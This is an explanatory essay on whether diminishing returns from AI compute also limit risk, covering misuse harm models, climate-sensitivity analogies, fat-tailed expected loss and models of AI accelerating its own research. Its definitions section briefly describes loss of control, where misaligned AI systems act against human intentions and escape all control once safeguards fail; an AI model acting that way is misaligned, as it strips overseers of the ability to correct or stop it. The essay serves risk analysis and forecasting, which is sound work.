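# How gains in AI capability translate into risk when returns diminish

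## The links between compute, capability and harm

AI scaling means improving AI models by training them with more computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes an estimate that training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model, has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Models trained with more compute score better on tests of mathematics, programming and scientific knowledge, but the returns diminish. Each additional unit of compute raises measured performance less than the one before, so each equal improvement takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last.

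More capable models can do more damage, either because people use them to attack others or because the models act in ways nobody intended. It is an open question whether risk grows more slowly when each additional unit of compute adds less capability.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly standard definition of risk, the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A risk estimate also needs to specify a time period. A 1 percent yearly chance of an event that would cost $10 billion is an expected loss of $100 million a year, and the chance of at least one such event in ten years is nearly 10 percent. A thousand frauds a year of $100,000 each would cause the same expected loss, though few people would call the two situations equally dangerous.

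The two most important kinds of risk here are misuse and loss of control. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) defines misuse as cases where an AI system assists a human actor in causing harm, for instance by breaking into a company's network or developing a biological weapon. The intent comes from a person, and the model may be working exactly as designed. Loss of control means that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. For a capable model to cause this through its own actions, it must also be misaligned, meaning that it tends to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. It must also have enough autonomy and access to act on that tendency, and safeguards must fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) therefore rejects inferring greater danger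 directly from greater capability and calls for separate evidence at each step.

### From computing operations to total harm

Effective compute is the amount of compute adjusted for better algorithms. Increasing it makes AI more capable, which changes how many harmful acts succeed or how many failures occur. Total harm is the sum of the harm from those acts and failures. Capability also feeds back into effective compute, because AI now helps to improve the algorithms.

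Effective compute adjusts the amount of compute for the efficiency of the algorithms, so a method that needs half as many operations counts as a doubling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives figures for two OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-4, released about four years apart. Training GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as many operations as training GPT-2. Algorithms also became about three times as efficient each year, which compounds to a factor of about 80. Together, these gains raised effective compute by a factor of between 100,000 and a million.

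Multiplying the two factors is a simplification, because a new algorithm may save more in a large training run than in a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of scale. If the old method uses *C* operations, the new one reaches the same performance with *C*/*f*(*C*). Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the yearly gain is 1.5 times for small runs and 2.5 times for the largest. Capability also depends on inference compute, the compute spent running a finished model on a task. Letting a model work through more intermediate steps before it answers has brought large gains in mathematics and software engineering, so the same trained model can show different capabilities on different inference budgets.

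Capability means what a model can do, as measured by a stated test or index. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale of general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They give every model *m* a capability *C* and every benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and fit all of these at once to the equation

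score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The zero and the unit are arbitrary; Epoch AI fixed them by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found Claude models doing better than their index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

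The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates it by timing human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve for how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the model's working time, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its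 current tasks, and one of the metric's main authors, writing for METR (2026), complained that many people overstate the metric's precision.

For misuse, the step from capability to harm has a simple accounting form. Anterola and colleagues write expected yearly harm along one route of attack as

*E*[*H*] = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the average harm per success. AI's contribution is this sum with AI help minus the sum without it, added up over all routes. A model can raise any of the three terms. It may bring in attackers who would not have tried, make each attempt likelier to work, or make each success more damaging. Access matters as well. Anterola and colleagues multiply harm by a factor set at 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers. The factor falls below 1 for restricted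 access and can exceed 1 for a model that anyone may download, since users can then copy it, retrain it and strip out its safeguards.

Estimating *P* from a test score takes judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) pairs each step of an attack with the benchmark that most resembles it. It uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, for steps that involve cryptography or inventive use of tools, and BountyBench, built from 40 real vulnerabilities, for steps that exploit working systems. The pairing is rough because a puzzle only partly resembles a defended network.

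### Three response shapes

The effect of increasing a link's input depends on the shape of the curve relating input to output. Most of the curves researchers propose have one of three shapes. The numbers below are invented to show how they differ.

| Compute (relative) | Logarithmic: one unit per tenfold | Power law: exponent 0.3 | Threshold: at 500 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
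| 100 | 2 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 7.9 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 15.8 | 100 |

Under a logarithmic response, output rises by the same amount each time compute increases tenfold. Under a power law, output is multiplied by the same factor each time, here by two. Returns diminish in both columns because the step from 1 to 10 takes nine extra units of compute and the next step takes ninety. Under a threshold, a hundredfold increase in compute has no effect and a slightly larger one produces the full effect, so earlier returns don't help predict later ones.

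Smooth improvement in a model's accuracy can produce a threshold in the tasks it can complete. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) consider a task of many steps where a single error ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*, and the longest task it can finish at success rate *s* has about ln *s* / ln *p* steps. At a success rate of 50 percent, a model that gets 90 percent of steps right can complete about 7 steps. At 99 percent accuracy it can complete 69, and at 99.9 percent, 693. The last improvement adds less than one percentage point of accuracy but makes the longest feasible task ten times as long. Across the same three accuracy levels, the chance of completing a 100-step task rises from almost zero to 37 percent to 90 percent.

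The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant through the task and that models never correct themselves. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by having models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a list. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. The formula helps explain why small gains can matter a great deal, but it is less useful for forecasting how far any given model will get.

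The shape of the relationship between compute and capability can also depend on how capability is measured. Cunningham and colleagues take from earlier work a slope of about 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, which is a logarithmic response. When it launched the index, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Together, these figures imply that ten times the compute doubles the time horizon three times, an eightfold increase, which is close to a power law with exponent 0.9. Whether returns diminish therefore depends on both the input and the measure of output, and a claim about capability in general needs a further argument for preferring one measure.

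### How responses combine along the chain

Elasticity gives a common unit for comparing links. It is the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in an input, with other inputs held fixed, or in symbols

*ε* = ∂ log *Y* / ∂ log *X*.

For a power law, the elasticity is the exponent. Elasticities multiply along a chain. If 1 percent more compute raises capability by 0.3 percent, and 1 percent more capability raises successful attacks by 5 percent, then 1 percent more compute raises successful attacks by 1.5 percent. Attacks grow faster than compute even though the returns from compute to capability diminish sharply.

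An elasticity as high as 5 is plausible if an attack has several phases and AI helps with all of them. Anterola and colleagues model an attack as a sequence of phases that must all succeed, each with its own probability given that the earlier ones worked, so that *P* is the product of those probabilities. If there are five phases and each has a 50 percent chance, the whole attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time. Raising every phase to 70 percent increases that to 17 percent, more than five times as often. But if AI helps with only one phase, even perfect help only doubles the attacker's chances, to about 6 percent, because the other four phases are as hard as before. Much of the disagreement about misuse is about which of these cases better describes a given kind of attack.

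Multiplying the two elasticities also removes part of the measurement problem. A scale that makes capability seem more responsive to compute will make harm seem less responsive to capability, so the product stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this property in their own model. It holds only when both elasticities use the same capability scale. Multiplying the elasticity of capability to compute from an ECI study by the elasticity of harm to capability from a time-horizon study, without converting between the scales, gives a meaningless number.

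### An example with tripling harm

Suppose capability rises by one unit with each tenfold increase in compute, and expected harm triples with each unit of capability. With compute *X* measured relative to today, capability is log₁₀ *X* units above today's level, and expected harm relative to today's is

*H* = 3^(log₁₀ *X*) = *X*^(log₁₀ 3) ≈ *X*^0.48.

Ten times the compute brings three times the harm, and a thousand times the compute brings 27 times the harm. Each extra operation therefore adds less expected harm than the one before, and in that sense the diminishing returns extend to risk.

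If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, near the middle of the historical range, capability rises steadily by about 0.65 units a year, while expected harm roughly doubles every year. After five years, compute has grown about 1,850-fold, capability has gained 3.3 units, and expected harm is 36 times what it was. A chart of capability alone would show only steady progress. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold annually and harm about 3.5-fold. If investment slows so that compute only doubles each year, harm takes about two years to double without those algorithmic gains.

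The result is most sensitive to the assumption that harm triples with each unit of capability. If harm doubled instead, the exponent would be 0.30. If it rose tenfold, the exponent would be exactly 1, and harm would grow in proportion to compute. If each unit added a fixed amount of harm, five years of the same growth would add 3.3 times that amount, and harm would not grow exponentially. The multiplier could even drop below one for a time, since defenders use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, and Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The multiplier is also unlikely to stay constant. A model that becomes reliable enough to complete a whole attack could push it far above three for one unit of capability, and a shortage of willing attackers or vulnerable targets might then lower it again.

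## Models with a fixed outside push, and how AI scaling differs

A fixed-forcing model describes how a system responds to an outside push whose size does not depend on the response. The best-studied example is the climate model used to estimate how much the Earth will warm as carbon dioxide accumulates. Carbon dioxide, like compute, has diminishing returns, and feedback amplifies the resulting warming by an uncertain amount. The climate case helps explain why diminishing returns do not rule out extreme outcomes, but it is only an illustration, because several of the climate model's assumptions fail for AI.

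### Climate sensitivity and the amplification formula

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature after a lasting doubling of the carbon dioxide concentration. Each doubling traps about the same amount of additional heat, so this push grows with the logarithm of the concentration. The first doubling from the pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million takes an extra 280 parts per million, and the next takes another 560.

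If nothing else changed, a doubling would warm the planet by about 1.2 degrees Celsius. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which also traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. The feedback factor *f* is the fraction of the warming that returns as further warming. The first 1.2 degrees lead to another 1.2*f* degrees, which lead to another 1.2*f*², and so on. If Δ*T*₀ is the warming before feedback, the total is

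Δ*T* = Δ*T*₀ (1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³ + …) = Δ*T*₀ / (1 − *f*).

The second step works because multiplying the whole series by *f* gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting this from the original series leaves (1 − *f*)Δ*T* = Δ*T*₀. If *f* is 0.5, the rounds add 1.2, 0.6, 0.3 degrees and so on, and the total approaches 2.4 degrees, so the amplification factor, 1/(1 − *f*), is 2. If *f* is 1 or more, the rounds never shrink and the temperature keeps rising.

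When several feedbacks amplify warming at once, their factors add up, and together they add more warming than the sum of what each would add alone. *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) gives average factors from one set of climate models: 0.42 for water vapour and the related change in temperature with height, 0.17 for clouds, and 0.11 for ice and snow. If each operated alone, the three would add a total of 1.3 degrees to the initial 1.2. Together they make *f* equal to 0.70 and add 2.8 degrees, because each one also amplifies the warming from the others.

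### Why the upper tail is long

Roe and Baker studied how uncertainty about *f* leads to uncertainty about warming. They used a normal distribution for *f* with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, values typical of climate-model studies. The formula then gives these results.

| Feedback factor *f* | Standard deviations from the mean | Amplification factor | Warming per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
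| 0.39 | −2 | 1.6 | 2.0 °C |
| 0.52 | −1 | 2.1 | 2.5 °C |
| 0.65 | 0 | 2.9 | 3.4 °C |
| 0.78 | +1 | 4.5 | 5.5 °C |
| 0.91 | +2 | 11.1 | 13.3 °C |

Symmetric uncertainty about *f* produces asymmetric uncertainty about warming. Lowering *f* by one standard deviation reduces warming by 0.9 degrees, while raising it by the same amount adds 2.0 degrees. A small error in *f* changes the amplification factor by roughly that error times the square of the amplification factor. That square is about eight near the mean of *f* and rises steeply as *f* approaches 1.

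Roe and Baker also concluded that learning more about individual feedbacks would do little to narrow the range of possible warming. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, accepted the amplification but called this claim a mathematical artefact. Roe and Baker had measured uncertainty about *f* by its standard deviation, but uncertainty about warming by the probability of a result between 4.5 and 8 degrees. The probability of landing in a fixed interval above the centre is a poor measure of spread. It is zero when the estimate is exact, rises as the estimate becomes vaguer, then falls as more of the probability lies outside the interval. The climate estimates were in the range where this probability barely changes. If the standard deviation of *f* halves from 0.20 to 0.10, the chance of 4.5 to 8 degrees stays at about 18 percent, but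 the chance of more than 8 degrees falls from about 16 percent to 2. Using ordinary measures of spread, Hannart and colleagues found that uncertainty about warming shrinks roughly in proportion to uncertainty about *f*.

Roe and Armour (2011), in *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, replied that no realistic improvement in knowledge of *f* would remove the asymmetry. In the feedback model, the median is 3.4 degrees and the middle 90 percent of the distribution runs from 2.1 to 8.6, so the range extends four times as far above the median as below it. Reducing that ratio to two would require cutting the standard deviation of *f* from 0.13 to 0.07, and making the two parts equal would require cutting it about 10,000-fold. They agreed that the range narrows as knowledge of *f* improves, but maintained that the chance of exceeding 4.5 degrees is much harder to reduce. The two sides mostly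 disagree about which measure of uncertainty matters.

Evidence about the total response can also shorten the tail, even if individual feedbacks remain uncertain. When Roe and Baker's paper appeared, the climate scientists' blog RealClimate argued that records of past climates made very high sensitivities less likely than the formula suggested. *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) later combined studies of feedback processes, the historical record and evidence from the distant past, and estimated a 66 percent chance that sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9 degrees. Sherwood and colleagues treat the amount of cooling during the last ice age as strong evidence against values above 4.5 degrees, because a planet that sensitive should have cooled more. High sensitivities are still not ruled out. According to *Constraints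 on low climate sensitivity models*, published by the Frontiers Planet Prize, satellite measurements count against models with low sensitivity, while many high-sensitivity models match them well.

### Fat tails and expected loss

An unlikely outcome can dominate expected loss if it is bad enough, so whether the tail matters for risk depends on how quickly damage grows. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) describes this as a race between falling probabilities and rising damages. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the probability of extreme values falls exponentially or faster. In a fat-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly, for instance as a power law.

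Weitzman illustrates the difference with a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution for climate sensitivity. Both have a median of 3 degrees and a 15 percent chance of exceeding 4.5 degrees. The chance of exceeding 6 degrees is 6 percent under the fat tail and 2 percent under the thin one, but the chance of exceeding 10 degrees is 1.4 percent under the fat tail and less than one in a million under the thin one. Data about ordinary outcomes can hardly distinguish the two distributions.

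The amplification formula can produce a fat tail by itself. If *f* might be arbitrarily close to 1, the probability that warming exceeds a very high level is roughly inversely proportional to that level. Suppose damage is proportional to warming. Warming of 20 to 40 degrees is then half as likely as warming of 10 to 20 degrees but twice as damaging, so both ranges contribute equally to expected loss. The range from 40 to 80 degrees adds the same amount, as does each further doubling, so the total grows without limit. Such temperatures are physically absurd, so the calculation needs an upper limit from outside the formula.

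Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, generalised this problem in his dismal theorem. He assumed that people dislike losses more when they are poorer and must estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. Under these assumptions, the amount they should give up today to secure one extra unit of future consumption has no upper bound. A finite answer requires a limit on how bad the worst outcome can be, and then depends heavily on that limit.

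The theorem holds only under strong conditions. The economist Nordhaus points out that infinite expected loss requires unlimited exposure as well as a fat tail. Weitzman himself shows that the result depends heavily on the assumed damage. Under a common formula in climate economics, 10 degrees of warming reduces world output by 19 percent. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year for two centuries, that loss leaves it 44 times its present size instead of 55 times. With damage that mild, even a fat tail hardly affects the result. *Testing the dismal theorem* applied a statistical test to the output of three widely used climate-economy models. The output of two did not support the theorem, and that of the third did when the distant future carried substantial weight.

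In his 2011 article, Weitzman also used the fat-tailed distribution to calculate the eventual warming at different concentrations of greenhouse gases. This result is less dramatic but more directly relevant to diminishing returns.

| Concentration (parts per million) | Median warming | Chance of at least 5 °C | Chance of at least 10 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.5 °C | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 2.5 °C | 6.5% | 0.8% |
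| 600 | 3.3 °C | 15% | 1.9% |
| 700 | 4.0 °C | 25% | 3.2% |
| 800 | 4.5 °C | 38% | 4.8% |
| 900 | 5.1 °C | 52% | 6.6% |

The first extra 100 parts per million raises median warming by 1.0 degree and adds 5 percentage points to the chance of reaching 5 degrees. The last raises median warming by only 0.6 degrees but adds 14 points to that chance. Returns diminish for the typical outcome, while each step adds more to the chance of crossing a dangerous threshold. This doesn't require a fat tail, because the steps also grow at first under a thin-tailed distribution as the median approaches the threshold. The shape of the tail matters more for thresholds far above the median.

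### Where AI departs from the climate model

In their supplementary material, Roe and Baker treat the climate forcing as a constant and calculate how the temperature adjusts. This is a simplification even for the climate, because warming can release methane and carbon dioxide from thawing soils. Weitzman cites an estimate that such releases would add 0.067 to the feedback factor, enough to turn 7 degrees of warming into 11.5. But most emissions come from human activity, and warming does not automatically lead people to burn more coal.

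For AI, the push depends directly on the response, because more capable models earn more revenue and attract more investment, which pays for more compute to train and run their successors. Cunningham and colleagues call this effect self-evident for individual companies, even if AI has not yet noticeably changed overall economic growth. A forecast that treats compute as an outside input therefore leaves out part of the feedback.

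*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) fixes the growth of compute in advance. Installed compute doubles every six months whatever the results, and developers divide it among customer services, capability research and safety research. Fixing compute growth removes the feedback loop through investment, but progress still accelerates because more capable models make research more productive. In the model's full-speed scenario, capability takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance from automating coding to surpassing the best human experts in all scientific fields, and about 3 months to cover the second half.

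The effect of doubling compute also changes over time. The effect of doubling carbon dioxide follows from the physics of the atmosphere, and Roe and Armour use the same value, about 3.7 watts per square metre, throughout their analysis. In AI, by contrast, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 reduced the initial training compute needed to match GPT-2's performance by a factor of 700, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Since AI helps to find such improvements, the feedback changes how much capability a given amount of compute produces, as well as the amount of compute. An estimate of capability gained per doubling therefore applies only to a particular period and set of methods.

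If the carbon dioxide concentration stays constant, warming eventually stops, and climate sensitivity describes this new equilibrium. AI research, by contrast, has no comparable equilibrium, because more capable AI speeds up progress. Even with human labour and compute held constant, algorithms can keep improving, and the strength of the feedback determines whether they do so ever more slowly or ever faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) therefore classifies the possibilities by their pattern of growth, such as exponential or faster than exponential, rather than by a final level.

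For this reason, a measure of feedback in AI research cannot simply replace *f* in the climate formula. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) offers the closest counterpart, the ratio of the feedback's strength to the rate at which further progress becomes harder. The effects of an improvement weaken from one development cycle to the next if the ratio is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues derive a similar threshold by multiplying the elasticities around the loop. A value of 0.6 in their model means that progress slows once outside inputs stop growing, not that capability will settle at 2.5 times the level it would have reached without feedback.

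Values above 1 also need different treatment. Roe and Baker regard them as unphysical for the climate, and found that excluding every value of *f* that gives more than 8 degrees of warming has little effect on the rest of the distribution. A similar cut-off for AI would exclude self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even with constant human labour and compute. Whether this can happen is one of the main disagreements about AI, so modellers should not settle it by leaving out the values that would allow it.

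Growth would still have limits after AI crossed the threshold. Sienicki and Sienicki list energy, hardware, the pace of experiments and human decisions among the things that could halt it. Cunningham and colleagues describe how progress could come in temporary spurts. Suppose that AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half of the compute. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, overall efficiency would only double, and the feedback would then fade until AI could improve the other process too. Ord adds that the time needed for each round of improvement probably cannot shrink towards zero, which would prevent the infinite growth that some equations predict. Growth could still be extremely fast before it reached such a limit.

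Capability also lacks a natural unit like the degree, so the shape of its tail depends on the choice of scale. Even in the climate model, the asymmetry disappears if you take the reciprocal of warming, which equals (1 − *f*)/1.2 and is symmetric whenever *f* is. Nobody measures warming that way, because physical effects such as melting ice depend on temperature. For AI, a long upper tail on one capability index could vanish on another. Conclusions about risk therefore require a tail in harm rather than in a test score.

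Finally, the harm from AI depends on how people respond and how much time they have. Defenders who use AI to repair software change how much harm a given capability causes, and attackers may then look for other targets. Adapting to a warmer climate, by contrast, does not change how much heat carbon dioxide traps. Ord argues that feedback in AI research would probably speed up the development of dangerous capabilities more than it would speed up safety research or society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between successive models would also remove the chance to learn from harm caused by moderately capable ones. Two paths to the same capability could therefore carry different risks, whereas in a climate model the final warming for a given concentration does not depend on how fast the concentration rose.

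### What carries over to AI

The amplification formula can still apply to AI, but to growth rates. Suppose that growing budgets and staff would by themselves improve algorithms by 10 percent a year, and that each 1 percent improvement lets AI do enough extra research to add another 0.5 percent. The yearly rate then approaches 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 percent, or 10/(1 − 0.5). The equations of Cunningham and colleagues lead to the same form if the elasticities stay constant, outside inputs grow steadily and the feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself.

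Uncertainty about the feedback then has the same lopsided effect as in the climate case, and compounding makes it larger. If the feedback strength in this invented example were 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, algorithmic efficiency would grow by 14, 20 or 33 percent a year, and after ten years algorithms would be 3.8, 6.2 or 18 times as efficient. Raising the feedback strength from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore adds almost five times as much efficiency as raising it from 0.3 to 0.5. How much of this asymmetry carries through to harm depends on the remaining links in the chain.

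Strong feedback also takes longer to reach its full effect. In the geometric series, the first five terms make up 97 percent of the total if *f* is 0.5, but only 41 percent if *f* is 0.9. Roe and Armour note that very high warming, if it happens at all, would take the longest to arrive. In AI research, a round of feedback may require developers to train, test and deploy a new model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that the length of the development cycle becomes the limit on amplification when research is otherwise fast. Strong feedback therefore does not by itself imply dramatic change within a year or two.

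The argument about expected loss carries over to AI in a weaker form. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among other catastrophes to which his theorem might apply, though he thought climate change more worrying and did not model the computer case. Even human extinction is a finite loss when counted in lives, so the infinite result does not follow. But a small chance of a very large loss can make up most of the expected loss. With a 99 percent chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 percent chance of 10 million, the expected toll is about 101,000, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely outcome. An estimate based only on the typical case would be about a hundred times too low.

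Climate researchers could use the last ice age to test how strongly the whole system responds, but AI has no earlier episode in which models did most of the research on their successors. Evidence about the upper tail therefore has to come from measuring the feedback as it develops. These measurements matter most when the feedback is strong, because an error of 0.05 in its strength then changes the growth rate much more. In the growth example, raising the strength from 0.30 to 0.35 adds about one percentage point to the yearly rate, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 adds nearly 17.

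## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Most models of AI-driven research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain long-run growth. It relates the speed at which technology improves to the amount of research labour *L* and the existing level of technology *A*:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*).

The constant *δ* stands for productivity per researcher. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If *λ* is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the rate at which technology improves. The exponent *β* is above 0 and reflects how ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In models of AI, *A* usually means the efficiency of algorithms.

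Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*), which falls as *A* rises if the number of researchers stays constant. If *β* is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by 29 percent. Steady growth therefore requires the number of researchers to keep growing. As Ord explains, Jones thought that technology had made this possible by allowing the population to grow. AI could increase research labour much faster than population growth does.

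### The exponent when AI does the research

Suppose that AI can do all AI research as well as people can. The amount of AI labour is then *L* = *CA*, where *C* is the compute available to run AI researchers, because algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips run twice as many of them. Substituting this into the equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × (*CA*)^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*) = *δC*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*).

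Better technology now provides more labour, which adds *λ* to the exponent, but it also leaves fewer easy ideas, which subtracts *β*. If compute stays constant, the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β* determines the pattern of growth. The hypothetical paths below all start at *A* = 1 with *λ* = 0.5 and *δC*^*λ* = 1 per year, and differ only in *β*, which sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

| Years | *β* = 0.75, exponent 0.75 | *β* = 0.5, exponent 1 | *β* = 0.25, exponent 1.25 |
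|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 20 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 55 | no finite value |

With an exponent below 1, the first doubling takes about nine months and each later one takes 19 percent longer than the last. Efficiency still rises without limit, and Ord points out that diminishing returns of this form can never stop progress on their own. With an exponent of exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes about eight months. With an exponent above 1, the first doubling takes nearly eight months and each later one takes 16 percent less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

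The curve on the third path has a vertical asymptote, a date by which it passes every finite level. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives a formula for the latest this date can be. If capability starts at 1 and grows at a rate of at least *a* times its own *p*-th power, with *p* above 1, the asymptote comes no later than 1/(*a*(*p* − 1)), which is four years on this path. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation would stop describing reality before that date, though it might first fit well over a very large range of capability.

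A weakness of the substitution *L* = *CA* is that it treats the quantity of labour as a replacement for its quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than a leading figure in the field. Ord thinks the model may instead understate how fast progress could become, because it describes an explosion only in the amount of labour, while AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent.

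### The elasticity condition

Cunningham and colleagues use a more general model in which people and AI work on algorithms together. It has two feedback loops. In the first, better algorithms directly affect how hard the next improvement is to find, as in Jones's equation. In the second, better algorithms raise AI capability, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total feedback is the sum over the loops. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

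(direct effect of efficiency on the rate of improvement) + (effect of efficiency on capability) × (effect of capability on the rate of improvement) > 1.

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the rate of improvement divided by the existing level of efficiency. If 1 percent more efficiency raises the rate of improvement by more than 1 percent, the growth rate rises.

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, 1 percent more efficiency raises capability by 0.5 percent, and 1 percent more capability raises the rate of improvement by 1 percent. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9, so progress would slow down without growth in human labour or compute. If AI becomes more useful to researchers, so that 1 percent more capability raises the rate of improvement by 1.4 percent, the total becomes 1.1 and progress would accelerate even without that growth. Jones's equation with full automation is a special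 case, in which the direct effect is 1 − *β* and the second loop has strength *λ*.

This approach lets researchers measure how strongly AI affects the rate of improvement without knowing the exact equation behind it. But the elasticities can change, as they do in the temporary growth spurts described earlier.

Even if progress in algorithms accelerates, many dangerous capabilities may lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that affect the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into research, so AI might become extremely good at tasks with quick, checkable results, such as programming and parts of mathematics, while improving much more slowly at others. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, the benefit they get from better algorithms must not shrink too quickly. A strong research loop could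 therefore speed up some routes to harm much more than others.

The loops through revenue and investment add to the total feedback, because they fund extra compute that makes AI more capable or speeds up research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that growth becomes explosive when technological and economic feedback together overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues combine such loops in a matrix of elasticities, which measure how strongly each accumulating quantity, such as algorithms or compute, speeds up the growth of every other one. The matrix's largest eigenvalue measures the strength of the whole system and must exceed 1 for growth to become explosive.

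In simple cases, this condition reduces to a sum. In the example with a total of 0.9, rescaling the capability loop to account for the direct effect gives 0.5/(1 − 0.4) = 0.83. Suppose that 1 percent more capability brings in 0.2 percent more money for compute, that 1 percent more training compute raises capability by 0.5 percent, and that 1 percent more research compute raises the rate of improvement by 0.6 percent. The loop through training compute adds 0.10, and the loop through research compute adds another 0.10. The total is 1.03, so the loops together sustain acceleration, although none could do so alone.

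These economic loops are slower than the software loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the main delay in the software loop at about three months, the time needed to train a new leading model. Better chip designs take many months to reach data centres, and new chip factories take years to build. Progress could therefore slow after a burst of software improvements and speed up again when AI-designed chips or AI-run factories come into use.

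### The reproduction number

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* approaches the same problem through a number modelled on the spread of disease. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other person on average. The corresponding number for AI research is

*R* = *χa*/*σ*.

Here *a* is the increase in research productivity that a small gain in capability could bring, *χ* is the fraction of this increase that survives testing, training and deployment, and *σ* is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Suppose a small gain in capability could make research 3 percent more productive, but slow reviews and failed experiments waste half of the benefit. If the same gain makes the next improvement 2 percent harder, *R* is 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75, and the effect fades over successive development cycles. If developers use 80 percent of the benefit instead, *R* rises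 to 1.2 and the effect grows. An organisation could therefore raise *R* above 1 by improving its testing and deployment, without a more capable model.

The size of the research effort does not appear in the formula because, in this model, more staff or compute speeds up both the feedback and the rate at which easy ideas run out, so the ratio stays the same. Rapid progress therefore does not prove that *R* is above 1. The paths in the earlier table show a similar effect. With four times as much compute, the path with an exponent of 0.75 would start twice as fast and reach 5.1 after one year, compared with 3.2 for the path with an exponent of 1.25. Both would reach 16 after two years, and only then would the accelerating path move ahead. Someone who looked only at the first year would misjudge which path was accelerating by itself.

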